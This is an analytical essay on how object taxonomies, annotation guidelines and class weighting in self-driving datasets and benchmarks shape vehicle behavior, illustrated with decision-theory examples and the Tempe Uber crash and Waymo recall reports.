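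The labels for the cyclist differ partly because Cityscapes annotators outline objects in sharp images, where they can tell the rider from the bicycle. That is much harder in a cloud of lidar points, and a car has to avoid the two as one object. Still, someone counting the people in these four scenes would find two in Cityscapes (the person and the rider) and one in *Mixed Signals*.

The last row has two answers because the *Mixed Signals* instructions contain two. Under the general rules, annotators should not label unclear objects. The rules for boxes instead require the "unsure" category, which is missing from the list of categories. Whichever rule annotators follow, a user of the dataset could wrongly conclude that a patch of road without labels is empty.

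### Rules by default

The *Mixed Signals* instructions are also good evidence of who writes the rules. They are a form with questions provided by Segments.ai, the company that supplied the annotators. Each question has a default that annotators follow if the customer doesn't answer. The customer's answer matches the default in 21 of the 25 questions about general labeling and boxes, including the one that sets the ten-point minimum.

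One of the exceptions shows that the customer did pay attention. By default, the box around a vehicle includes any cars on its trailer, but the customer wanted vehicles on trucks to have their own boxes. A transporter carrying six cars is therefore labeled as at least seven objects.

The form has a table for edge cases, with columns for the case, how to handle it and an example. The table is blank apart from the word "Extreme", and the version history is empty. The form ends with two additional questions, one about the colors on the annotator's screen and one about the badly timed sensors.

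We shouldn't read too much into a blank table, because the annotators may have asked about difficult cases by email, and the team reports rigorous quality control. Accepting a default can also be the right decision, since a company that has labeled many datasets probably knows more about labeling boxes than a university group doing it for the first time. But a default may not suit every vehicle. Segments.ai itself warns in *Writing labeling guidelines for autonomy and multi-sensor use cases* (2024) that copying a public dataset's guideline is often not straightforward, partly because vehicles carry different sensors. By the formula above, if other settings are similar, ten points from a 128-channel lidar, like those on the *Mixed Signals* vehicles, correspond to a greater distance than ten points from the 32-channel lidar used for nuScenes.

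### How rules arise in companies

Carmakers and their suppliers rarely publish their guidelines, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from interviews. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 participants at six companies and four research institutes in Europe. They sorted the reported problems into 18 types of error: six of completeness, five of accuracy and seven of consistency. They left out any problem that came up three times or fewer, which is reasonable for a checklist but means a rare and dangerous problem would not be on it.

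Their companion paper on annotation requirements, *RE for AI in Practice*, has an identical table of interviewees, so the two papers should count as one body of evidence.

One interviewee, the head of research at a supplier, had worked with a taxonomy that didn't include trams, and explained that it came from the US, where trams are less common. Saeeda and colleagues classify this as an accuracy problem, a mismatch in the level of detail, but it seems more basic than that. An annotator in Gothenburg, however careful, can only label a tram as a bus or leave it out, because the taxonomy has no correct label for it.

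Another participant, a university researcher, recalled doubts about whether a pedestrian on a scooter should count as relevant. The question was whether to label this person at all, rather than whether to label them as a pedestrian or a rider. The same researcher said the guideline hadn't strictly defined which pedestrians were relevant. A guideline that uses "relevant" without a strict definition leaves the decision to annotators, who often lack the information to make it. An engineer at another supplier reported that annotators often say they could do better if they knew what the data was supposed to train.

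The companion paper gives a similar example, uncertainty about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. (In the nuScenes benchmark, the answer is yes.)

Gaps in the coverage of edge cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews that Saeeda and colleagues conducted, but each gap that a team closes makes its guidelines longer. Someone at an annotation company complained about 140-page guidelines and argued that annotators shouldn't have to read that much. A data scientist said that a guideline can't be very concise and also cover every detail, and a quality expert found that attempts to pin down edge cases kept turning up more exceptions. At some point, an additional rule may cause more errors than it prevents, because annotators overlook it. No interviewee gave a figure for that point, and it presumably depends on how well the annotators know the project. Several recommended pictures and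 worked examples over more text, and one team tests its guidelines on annotators before using them.

Teams write many rules only after an annotator runs into a problem. One interviewee described the process as mostly ad hoc, with the requirements evolving alongside the data collection. This is a sensible way to find gaps in the rules, but it leaves earlier labels out of date. Some teams send finished batches back for correction when they add a new property. Others can't easily do so because they don't know which batch followed which version of the rules. If a team decides halfway through a project that scooter riders are not pedestrians and doesn't relabel the first half, the model will learn from both rules, and nobody could detect the inconsistency from the class list.

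Money also affects whether annotators follow the rules. Interviewees reported that annotators skip edge cases to meet quotas, and that one team cut its manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. A skipped object looks the same in the data as one that the guideline told annotators to ignore.

Some participants did connect the rules to what the vehicle would do. A validation expert at a carmaker warned against "optimistic" boxes, because underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance. The *Mixed Signals* instructions similarly allow a box to be slightly larger than the object, provided that every part is inside, including side mirrors. *Annotation Instructions*, a help page from the annotation company Kognic, uses the exclusion of side mirrors as its example of a rule a customer might specify. Under that rule, a car's box could be 15 or 20 centimeters narrower on each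 side, which is a lot for a vehicle squeezing past the car on a narrow street.

### Who gets to decide

The interviewees were mainly researchers, engineers and quality experts, and one of their interviewers works at Kognic. The best source for the annotators' side is *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, for which Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria. They found that annotators' work depended heavily on the interests and priorities of people above them, whereas earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on the subjectivity of individual annotators. Clients chose the categories, managers passed them down, and annotators largely accepted them as given, a process the researchers call imposition.

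If they are right, some common remedies target the wrong people. Training annotators or hiring a more diverse group of them can reduce mistakes in applying a rule, but won't do much about a rule that came from the client. The tram example fits this account well, as does the complaint in both interview papers that annotators don't know the purpose of their work.

"Imposition" may be too strong a word for some of this. A client who pays for labels has to specify them, and Winograd's point that large organizations need uniform categories also applies here. The study also looked at image annotation in general, and a decision about side mirrors raises fewer questions of power than sorting faces by race.

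Annotation companies seem to have considerable influence over the rules. The expert who complained about 140-page guidelines said that clients often provide them and that the annotation company frequently revises them. The defaults in *Mixed Signals* came from the vendor rather than the client. The people who draw the boxes seem to have little influence. In Kognic's software, only project managers, developers and administrators can create or manage instructions.

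Rules can also change without anyone deciding to change them. A researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that carmakers define requirements but may not share them directly with suppliers, and that the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time annotators receive them. Teams that label data internally, by contrast, explain the details in meetings and then forget them.

### What the standards leave to the developer

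ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems that use AI in production vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses the risk that a vehicle behaves dangerously because of problems such as inadequate output from an AI system. The contents list of an August 2024 ISO draft includes a clause on data, with general requirements, and guidance on deriving safety requirements and setting thresholds. The standard therefore treats data, which includes labels, as a safety matter. But it has to be general because it covers every kind of AI in a car that affects safety. The developer still has to decide whether a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian, and how many lidar points are needed for that person to be counted.

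OpenLABEL is more specific, but it mostly covers file formats. ASAM (2021), a standards organization for the car industry, developed it after finding that organizations categorized and described objects in very different ways. The standard defines a format for labels, methods for drawing them, and a set of tags for describing traffic scenarios. It can prevent two companies that write the angles of a box in different orders from misreading each other's data, even if they don't agree on what counts as a pedestrian.

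According to the concept paper that ASAM published before the standard, every object must have a field for its type, but the field can be empty, and its meaning is usually up to the annotator. One annotator might write "Person" and another "Pedestrian". Users can link a type to an ontology, a formal description of what the terms mean and how they relate, but they choose which one. ASAM deliberately left these choices open, explaining that labels need to fit the taxonomy of the user or company.

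The format lets annotators avoid some identity questions by recording relations between objects. The OpenLABEL concept paper gives the example of a pedestrian and a bicycle. Annotators could label the person and the bicycle separately and record whether she is pushing or riding it, so that a developer could sort the cases later. This takes more work per object and only helps if the guideline requires it. In interviews by Saeeda and colleagues about three years after OpenLABEL's release, one participant still said that there was no common standard and that every company followed its own guideline.

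## The argument that a taxonomy is a value specification

The idea that a taxonomy specifies values can mean at least three things:

- The weak claim is that a taxonomy limits which differences between objects can affect what the vehicle does.
- The middle claim is that a taxonomy, together with how common each class is and how heavily training weights it, also sets how bad one error is compared with another.
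- The strong claim is that the trained model itself comes to hold values.

The weak and middle claims are about what developers have specified, whether or not they meant to. The strong claim is about the model and needs a different kind of evidence.

### How a merged class limits what a vehicle can do

The weak claim rests on three premises:

1. The planner's action toward an object depends on the object only through its class.
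2. The taxonomy puts two kinds of object in the same class.
3. The best action is different for each kind.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, the vehicle acts the same way toward both kinds of object. If premise 3 is also true, the vehicle acts wrongly toward at least one of them, no matter how accurate its perception model is.

We can also calculate how much this costs. Suppose that every action toward an object has a cost, which combines expected harm with delay. A planner that receives only the class can do no better than to pick, for each class, the action with the lowest average cost over the objects in it:

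best achievable cost = sum over classes of P(class) × min over actions of E[cost | class]

P(class) is the share of objects in the class, and E[cost | class] is the average cost of an action over that class. Splitting a class never raises the lowest achievable cost, because the planner can still choose the same action for both parts. The split lowers the cost if the best action differs between the two parts.

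In an invented example, a vehicle approaches pedestrians on a sidewalk. Slowing down has a loss of 1. Passing at speed has an expected loss from harm of 0.5 if the pedestrian is an adult and 20 if it is a child, because children are more likely to run into the road. One pedestrian in a hundred is a child, close to the share of children among the boxes that nuScenes merges into "pedestrian".

| Policy | Cost per adult (99%) | Cost per child (1%) | Average cost |
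|---|---|---|---|
| Slow for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass everyone at speed | 0.5 | 20 | 0.695 |
| Slow only for children | 0.5 | 1 | 0.505 |

With one merged class, only the first two policies are available. Passing has the lower average cost, so the vehicle never slows, even for a toddler. The planner has the right cost for children but cannot apply it. With two classes, the vehicle slows for children, and the average cost falls to 0.505.

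A merged class can also make a vehicle too cautious. If more than 2.6% of pedestrians were children, the average penalty for passing would exceed 1, and the vehicle would slow for every pedestrian. Children would be safer, and the only harm from the merger would be unnecessary delays.

The figure of 0.505 assumes perfect classification. Suppose instead that the perception model correctly labels 80% of children but also labels 5% of adults as children. About six out of seven pedestrians labeled "child" are then adults, which is very low precision. Slowing for all of them is still worthwhile, and the average cost is 0.568, much lower than with the merged class.

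### Why accurate description doesn't settle the choice

One objection is that labels only describe. "Pedestrian" correctly describes a child, and an annotator who draws a box around her expresses no preference.

A result in statistics helps show what is wrong with this argument. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise, without making new observations. Anyone can produce "pedestrian" from "adult" and "child", so the finer list is at least as useful however the errors are weighted. When there are only two possibilities, as with adult and child, the comparison depends on two error rates, as Blackwell (1953) explains in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. Here they are the rates of missed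 children and false alarms.

Many class lists are not finer or coarser versions of each other. For example, Cityscapes divides people by how they move, and another team might divide them by age. Neither list can be produced from the other, so by Blackwell's theorem each is better for some decisions. Both describe the street correctly, so a team that can label only one of these splits can't choose between them by accuracy and has to judge, at least implicitly, which decisions matter more.

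The theorem doesn't imply that every list should be as fine as possible, because it assumes that extra information is free and that the planner uses it well. Extra classes cost money and lead to labeling mistakes.

The argument may also apply too broadly. A blurry camera makes distant adults and children look the same, which also forces the vehicle to treat different outcomes as equal. Under the broad definition used here, the lens would be a value specification, though few people would call it one. The difference between a lens and a taxonomy is mostly practical, since a taxonomy discards information that the sensors have already recorded, and changing a written rule is easier than replacing the cameras on a fleet. So the weak claim is modest, although it is true of any system that meets its premises.

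### Which objects can share a class

Every taxonomy has to merge things that differ, since no two pedestrians are identical. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, have studied when merging does no harm. They use the term "state abstraction" for treating different situations as the same to make a problem smaller.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares several tests for deciding whether to merge two situations. A strict test requires that each action bring the same reward and have the same consequences in both. A looser one requires only that each action have the same long-run value in both. The loosest requires only that the best action be the same. A planner can still act optimally after any of these mergers, but the loosest kind can mislead a program that is still learning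 what to do.

The adult and the child fail even the loosest test, because the best action is to pass one and slow for the other. But if slowing cost 0.4 instead of 1, the vehicle would slow for both, and merging them would lose nothing. Whether a merger is harmless therefore depends on the costs, and anyone who merges two classes is making an assumption about them, perhaps without realizing it. The assumption is often safe. A hatchback and a sedan, for example, probably call for the same action under any reasonable costs. nuScenes merges police officers with ordinary adults, who usually call for the same action too, but not when the officer is directing traffic.

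Exact tests are too strict for real streets because they fail wherever no two situations are quite alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. Abel and colleagues instead merged nearly identical situations and proved limits on how much worse the resulting behavior can be. This is closer to what a class list does. But the guarantee is useful only if the merged situations are similar in the respects that matter for action, such as the long-run value of each choice, and situations with passing costs of 0.5 and 20 are not.

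### What reaches the planner besides the class

Engineers may object to premise 1 on the grounds that a vehicle avoids anything solid, whatever its class. They are largely right, as Autoware's class-free obstacle points show.

Driving involves more than avoiding solid objects, however. In the example, the risk comes from a child who is still on the sidewalk. Suppose she steps out 15 meters ahead of a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour. With half a second to react and firm braking (7 meters per second squared), the car needs about 21 meters to stop, so it hits her at roughly 32 kilometers an hour. At 30 kilometers an hour, it would have stopped in about 9 meters. The obstacle system is equally good in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the car slowed down before she became an obstacle, and that decision depends on a prediction. In many systems, the prediction depends on the class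 assigned to the object, as it did for the pedestrian killed by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

A planner may also receive an object's size and speed. A child is usually shorter than an adult, so a developer could program the vehicle to slow for any short pedestrian without adding a class. Map data about schools could help too. The formula still holds if we replace "class" with everything the planner receives. The weak claim then becomes narrower, because a taxonomy limits the vehicle's behavior only for differences that no other signal conveys. Box height may be enough to identify children, but it won't identify a pedestrian who is blind or drunk.

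### How frequencies and weights set the cost of errors

The middle claim needs a further argument, because merging classes hides errors between them but doesn't rank the errors that remain. Perception is uncertain, so a model must sometimes risk one mistake to avoid another. In training, each class affects the total loss according to how many examples it has and how heavily the developer weights them, so these quantities influence which mistake the model makes. If the vehicle acts on the model's label, they also influence who bears the risk.

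Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, provides the mathematics. Let C(i, j) be the cost of acting as if an object belongs to class i when it really belongs to class j. The best choice for an object x is the class i that minimizes

sum over j of P(j | x) × C(i, j)

It can therefore be right to act as if a pedestrian is a child even when she is probably an adult. With two classes, the rule reduces to a threshold on the probability of "child":

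threshold = extra cost of a false alarm / (extra cost of a false alarm + extra cost of a miss)

In the example, slowing for an adult is 0.5 worse than passing, and passing a child is 19 worse than slowing. The vehicle should therefore slow for anyone whose probability of being a child is above 0.5 / 19.5, or 2.6%. A system that acts on the most probable label has a threshold of 50%, which is right only if both errors are equally bad, but here passing a child is 38 times as bad as slowing for an adult.

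Elkan also proved that a developer can move the threshold by changing the training data. To make a 50% threshold produce the same decisions as a 2.6% one, the developer can keep one adult in 38, or keep all the adults and count each child 38 times. The second option means multiplying each example's cross-entropy loss by a weight for its reference class.

If children have a weight of 38 and adults a weight of 1, a model minimizes its average loss by giving "child" a probability of 50% when the true chance is 2.6%. Changing the class proportions can therefore have the same effect as changing how heavily each error counts. A developer who trains on the data as recorded and acts on the most probable label has implicitly treated missing a child as no worse than slowing unnecessarily.

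The same arithmetic applies to deciding whether an object is there. Autoware's default detector drops candidates that score below 0.35. If the scores were accurate probabilities and correct decisions carried no penalty, this threshold would be right for someone who considers a missed object 1.9 times as bad as a false detection. That ratio may be sensible for a trailer but seems low for a pedestrian.

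### Can the planner supply the values instead?

A good engineering answer to the middle claim is to keep perception neutral and put the values in the planner. Elkan argues that rebalancing the data has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and he similarly recommends training on the data as given, estimating probabilities and applying the costs afterward. This keeps the costs in one place, where people can inspect and change them without retraining.

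This approach can also correct for a change of setting. Suppose a model was trained on data from streets where 1% of pedestrians are children, and it gives a pedestrian a 10% chance of being a child. Outside a school where 20% of pedestrians are children, Elkan's formula for a new base rate raises this 10% to 73%. The correction assumes that only the proportions of children and adults differ from the training data, and not how they look.

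So the middle claim is true only of some systems. Class frequencies determine how heavily an error counts if an earlier stage passes on only the top label, or discards weak candidates before they reach the planner. They don't if the planner receives reliable probabilities and combines them with explicit penalties for errors. Autoware has elements of both designs. Its object message can hold a probability for each class, but its crosswalk module has only an on/off switch for each label.

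Moving the values to the planner doesn't restore the distinctions lost when classes are merged. If the model outputs a 99% chance of "pedestrian", no later step can calculate the chance of "child" from that number.

The taxonomy is still relevant to values because developers tend to define the planner's penalties by class. The documentation of nuPlan (2023), a planning benchmark from Motional, gives an unusually explicit example. It sorts collisions that the planner should have prevented into three groups, and accepts none with pedestrians and cyclists, none with vehicles, and one with "objects", a group that includes traffic cones and everything else.

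The class definitions determine what belongs in each group. Tactics2D's *NuPlan* page, which reproduces them from the database, shows that "pedestrian" includes strollers and wheelchairs, while "generic object" includes animals, debris and permanent poles. Hitting a wheelchair user therefore counts the same as hitting someone on foot, and hitting a dog counts the same as hitting a pole. The rule for wheelchairs is more protective than in the same company's nuScenes detection benchmark, which treats them as void. One can defend either grouping animals with objects or giving them more protection, since swerving to save one may endanger people. But nuPlan's class definitions determine how many collisions are acceptable, which makes them a value specification in any ordinary sense.

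### Driving systems without a fixed class list

As of 2026, the most serious objection to both claims is that new systems may not need classes. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) defines an end-to-end driving model as one that takes in raw sensor data, outputs a planned path and can be trained as a whole. Engineers do not have to decide what information passes between its parts.

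Some developers moved away from programmer-chosen attributes because of this problem. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying of the company's older, modular software that "codifying human values was really difficult". In the same article, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that nobody can simply list the variables needed to drive well. In older systems, programmers chose which attributes to store, such as a vehicle's type and whether its turn signal was on. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's current model instead learns an embedding for each object, which could encode details such as the position of a pedestrian's head and arms.

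Premise 1 is false for a system that drives without a class list. If human drivers slow down for children, a model that learns to imitate them could do the same without anyone having labeled a child. The weak claim doesn't apply to that model's driving decisions, which limits the argument. But many of these systems still use human categories in their training, testing or choice of data.

#### Labels in the score

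Many researchers compare end-to-end planners on *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on a redistribution of nuPlan's data. The planner sees sensor data and proposes a path, and a simulation moves the vehicle along it for four seconds among the labeled boxes. The score is

(no collision × stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The collision term is 0 if the vehicle is at fault in hitting another vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. A path that makes full progress in perfect comfort but drives straight into something gets no points for time to collision. It scores 0 if it hits a pedestrian and 0.5 × 7/12, or 0.29, if it hits a traffic cone. Given nuPlan's classes, hitting a dog would presumably also score 0.29. A path that brakes sharply for the dog, and loses only the comfort points, scores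 0.83. Braking for an animal still scores higher than hitting it, but a planner that hits animals ranks above one that hits people.

Developers also use these scores for training. *iPad* (2025), an end-to-end planner, computes them for its proposed paths during training, including the 0.5 for collisions with static objects. *CLOVER* (2026) adopts the NAVSIM score as its main measure of a path's quality, and *FlowR2A* (2026) sets out the same two collision penalties. These planners take in raw images, but their training signal for path quality depends on which objects annotators boxed and how they classified them.

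*NAVSIM* acknowledges that its data has "missing classes in the label space". An object without a bounding box can't cause a collision in the simulation, so a planner loses no points for driving through it. The second version of the benchmark cancels a penalty if the recorded human driver also incurred it. This removes many false alarms and makes one driver's conduct the standard for that scene.

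#### Ratings from people

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, criticize this kind of score because it needs annotated positions for everything the vehicle might hit, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds. Their Waymo dataset contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations. For each one, raters choose three possible paths and score them from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points, and raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency.

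The ratings don't depend on an object's class, so a rater can penalize a path for hitting a bird that no taxonomy includes. But they still specify values, since one safety fault lowers a rating as much as two minor ones. If the rules are read literally, a path whose only fault is a collision would get 8, although 6 is enough for a path to count as safe. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults, as one that ends in a crash usually would. A model's path is scored by its closeness to the rated paths, and the minimum is 4, so a harmless wrong turn and a serious collision can get the same score.

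The ratings also serve as a training signal. Poutine, the highest-scoring model among the submissions that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, used the rater score as its reward in reinforcement learning.

Waymo uses classes earlier, when it selects the recordings. Its software searched driving logs using automatic labels for objects, tracks and predicted motion, and sorted the results into 11 types of scenario. One type, "Foreign Object Debris", includes animals with furniture and broken glass. In a test on 6.4 million miles, the search kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about a third of those. A rare situation that the automatic labels miss is unlikely to reach a rater unless someone finds it another way.

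#### Text prompts

An open-vocabulary detector takes a written description, such as "child on a scooter", and finds the parts of an image that match it. It can recognize things that were never on a class list because it learned from large numbers of captioned images. Xu and colleagues similarly used Google's Gemini model to search Waymo's database for unusual objects.

Text prompts make a taxonomy much easier to change, since a developer can write a new prompt in a minute instead of having every pedestrian relabeled. But someone still has to think of including a prompt for children, and a list of prompts that a vehicle uses on every trip is effectively a taxonomy. There is also no annotation guideline that defines whether "pedestrian" includes a wheelchair user, so the answer depends on how thousands of people happened to use the word in their captions.

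Prompts can also contain value judgments directly. For *nuReasoning*, a model scored driving clips using a written rubric. The rubric gives 5 or 6 points to situations that call for slowing or yielding without an immediate near-conflict, and 7 or 8 to situations such as "negotiation with vulnerable road users." Only clips with at least 5 points went to human experts, who accepted about 82% of them. The experts could remove overrated clips, but they never saw clips that the model had wrongly scored below 5.

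A concept can also appear in a model's text without affecting its driving. The title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* indicates that a model can write down a sensible reason and plan a path that doesn't fit it.

#### What companies keep

Among the companies, Waymo has published the most detail about what it retains. Waymo trains its model end to end but uses the model's explicit objects for simulations, reinforcement learning feedback, and checks on the road. *ML at Waymo*, a set of slides by the head of its machine-learning platform, Tsui (2026), shows text prompts among the model's inputs. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says that automatic labelers categorize the data used to retrain its models. It also argues there for letting data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.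 Waymo seems to have moved its categories from the middle of the driving system to the systems that train and check it.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further toward pure end-to-end driving, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A Waymo vice president told Axios that such systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Axios notes, since high standards favor the company with the longest record. If its rivals succeed with little labeled data, the weak claim will apply to fewer vehicles. Those companies would still need a way to judge whether their cars drive well, and they would have to define "cyclist" to count injured cyclists in a safety report.

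### Whether the model itself holds values

None of this supports the strong claim. A perception model estimates an object's class but doesn't choose between outcomes, and its estimates would be the same if hitting a child were harmless. A planner trained on collision penalties or human ratings is a better candidate for having values, because it ranks possible paths. But it may have learned to favor something that merely accompanied high scores in training, a problem known as goal misgeneralization. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the planner has the values its developers intended, or any values at all.

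Concepts provide a more plausible link between classes and values. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a machine that gets the concepts wrong will get the values wrong too. In their example, someone is standing in a bike lane, and an observer who assumes that the person knows about bike lanes might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

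One test of the idea used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. In a simulated maze, a walker prefers one goal but doesn't realize that some blocks have passages through them. In two of three mazes, the preferred goal is out of reach without the passages, so the walker goes to the other one. A standard program, which assumes that the walker understands the maze, inferred the wrong preference with high confidence. A program that also modeled what the walker might not have noticed inferred the right one. A hundred participants, asked the same questions, gave answers much closer to the second program's.

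Rane and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the damage:

performance gap ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × D

R is the largest possible reward, γ (between 0 and 1) is how much future rewards count, and D is how far the person's picture of the world differs from the true one. The gap is zero when D is zero, but the limit is less informative when D is large. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than 20 in total value, yet the formula allows a gap of more than 20 once D exceeds 0.22, and D can be as high as 2. The maze experiment is therefore better evidence than the formula that the problem can occur.

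In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extend this into a general argument that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The reasoning seems to carry over to driving taxonomies, although neither paper is about them, and in the maze the person lacks a concept, whereas with a merged class the machine does. Suppose a program learns what drivers care about by watching them, and its only class for people on foot is "pedestrian". If the drivers slow for every child and for no adults, the program might find that they slow for one pedestrian in a hundred, apparently at random. It would probably infer that they rarely think slowing is worth the delay, and it would be wrong about their values even though every recording of their behavior was correct.

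## Crashes and recalls in which behavior depended on a category

Class lists and formulas show how a category could change what a vehicle does, and official documents sometimes confirm that it did. These documents come mainly from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines a probable cause, but does not assign fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. When a company recalls a driving system, it files a report with NHTSA describing the defect.

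None of the filings and investigation reports quoted here includes an annotation guideline, and press coverage of Waymo's two latest recalls doesn't mention one. Companies also write their own recall reports, and four of the Waymo reports below leave the cause of the defect blank or mark it "NR", for "not reported". An outsider can therefore often see that a category affected a car's behavior, but not how annotators labeled the objects in the model's training data.

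If a company's remedy solves a problem without changing the categories or labels, those categories didn't make the failure inevitable.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the software recorded.

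The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects labeled "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. It counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

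| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
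| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road, but the software never predicted that she would continue across. It treated her as stationary when it labeled her "other", and as traveling along a lane when it labeled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to predict any movement. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, which could have shown that she was moving sideways.

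An earlier prediction would have given the car enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 meters from the point of collision and traveling at 72 kilometers an hour. Braking at about 3 meters per second squared would have stopped it in time. The software treated a situation as an emergency only if it required braking at more than 7 meters per second squared.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. Uber's emergency procedure first delayed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. The car covered about 19 meters in that second. The software would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. It couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 63 kilometers an hour.

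Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Neither the pause nor the rule against braking only to soften an impact depended on an object's class. Both specify values because they weigh unnecessary braking against a worse collision, but Uber's engineers put them in the emergency procedure rather than in the labels.

#### What a correct label would have changed

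Uber's software gave no explicit goal to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk, but the NTSB explains that it could still predict a crossing path from their observed velocity, as long as it kept detecting them and labeling them as pedestrians. A common press account, that the software made no allowance for jaywalkers, is therefore too simple. The software never labeled this woman as a pedestrian, so a correct and stable label might have produced the right prediction.

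The crash is good evidence that a label can change what a vehicle does, but much weaker evidence about annotation. The software put the woman in the residual category because it couldn't identify her, not because the list had no category for her. The training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles at night, the guideline may have covered them poorly, or the model may have failed despite good labels.

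After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even if that can only make a collision less severe. Neither change requires a new class or corrected labels, which suggests that the problem lay in the design of later parts of the system.

The Tempe crash shows that a label can control which other information the later stages use. When classes are merged, a planner may still recover the lost distinction from other signals, such as speed. In Tempe, the sensors had supplied those signals, but the software set them aside because the label had changed.

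#### The probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than classification, as the probable cause. It found that she failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of testing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking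 without fully replacing them.

The findings list misclassification as a known limitation whose risk Uber failed to manage. That seems right for a test vehicle, since developers expect unfinished software to make mistakes and put a person in the car to catch them. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so there would be one less safeguard against a similar mistake.

### Poles, gates and chains

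On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. It caused some damage to the car and no injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
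- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

Waymo's report doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how bad it would be to hit an object. A car needs an estimate like this because it shouldn't brake hard for a plastic bag. The perception system must have detected the pole to score it, so the crash wasn't simply a failure of detection. If a planner treats low-scoring objects as harmless, more confident detection won't make it avoid them.

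The damage score is the closest thing in these filings to an explicit value specification, since it apparently ranks objects by how much a collision with them matters. But it is a score rather than a class, and Waymo has not published whether annotators rate objects for damage, engineers derive the score from an object's class, or a model learns it in some other way. The pole collision would be directly a matter of annotation only if annotators rate the objects.

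The remedy doesn't settle the question either. Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and it added the missing hard edges to the map. According to the company's list of conditions, the new edges would have prevented the collision even if the perception system had still given the pole the same score.

A recall the following year covered collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven of them, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the company's system detected the objects or how it responded to them, without specifying which.

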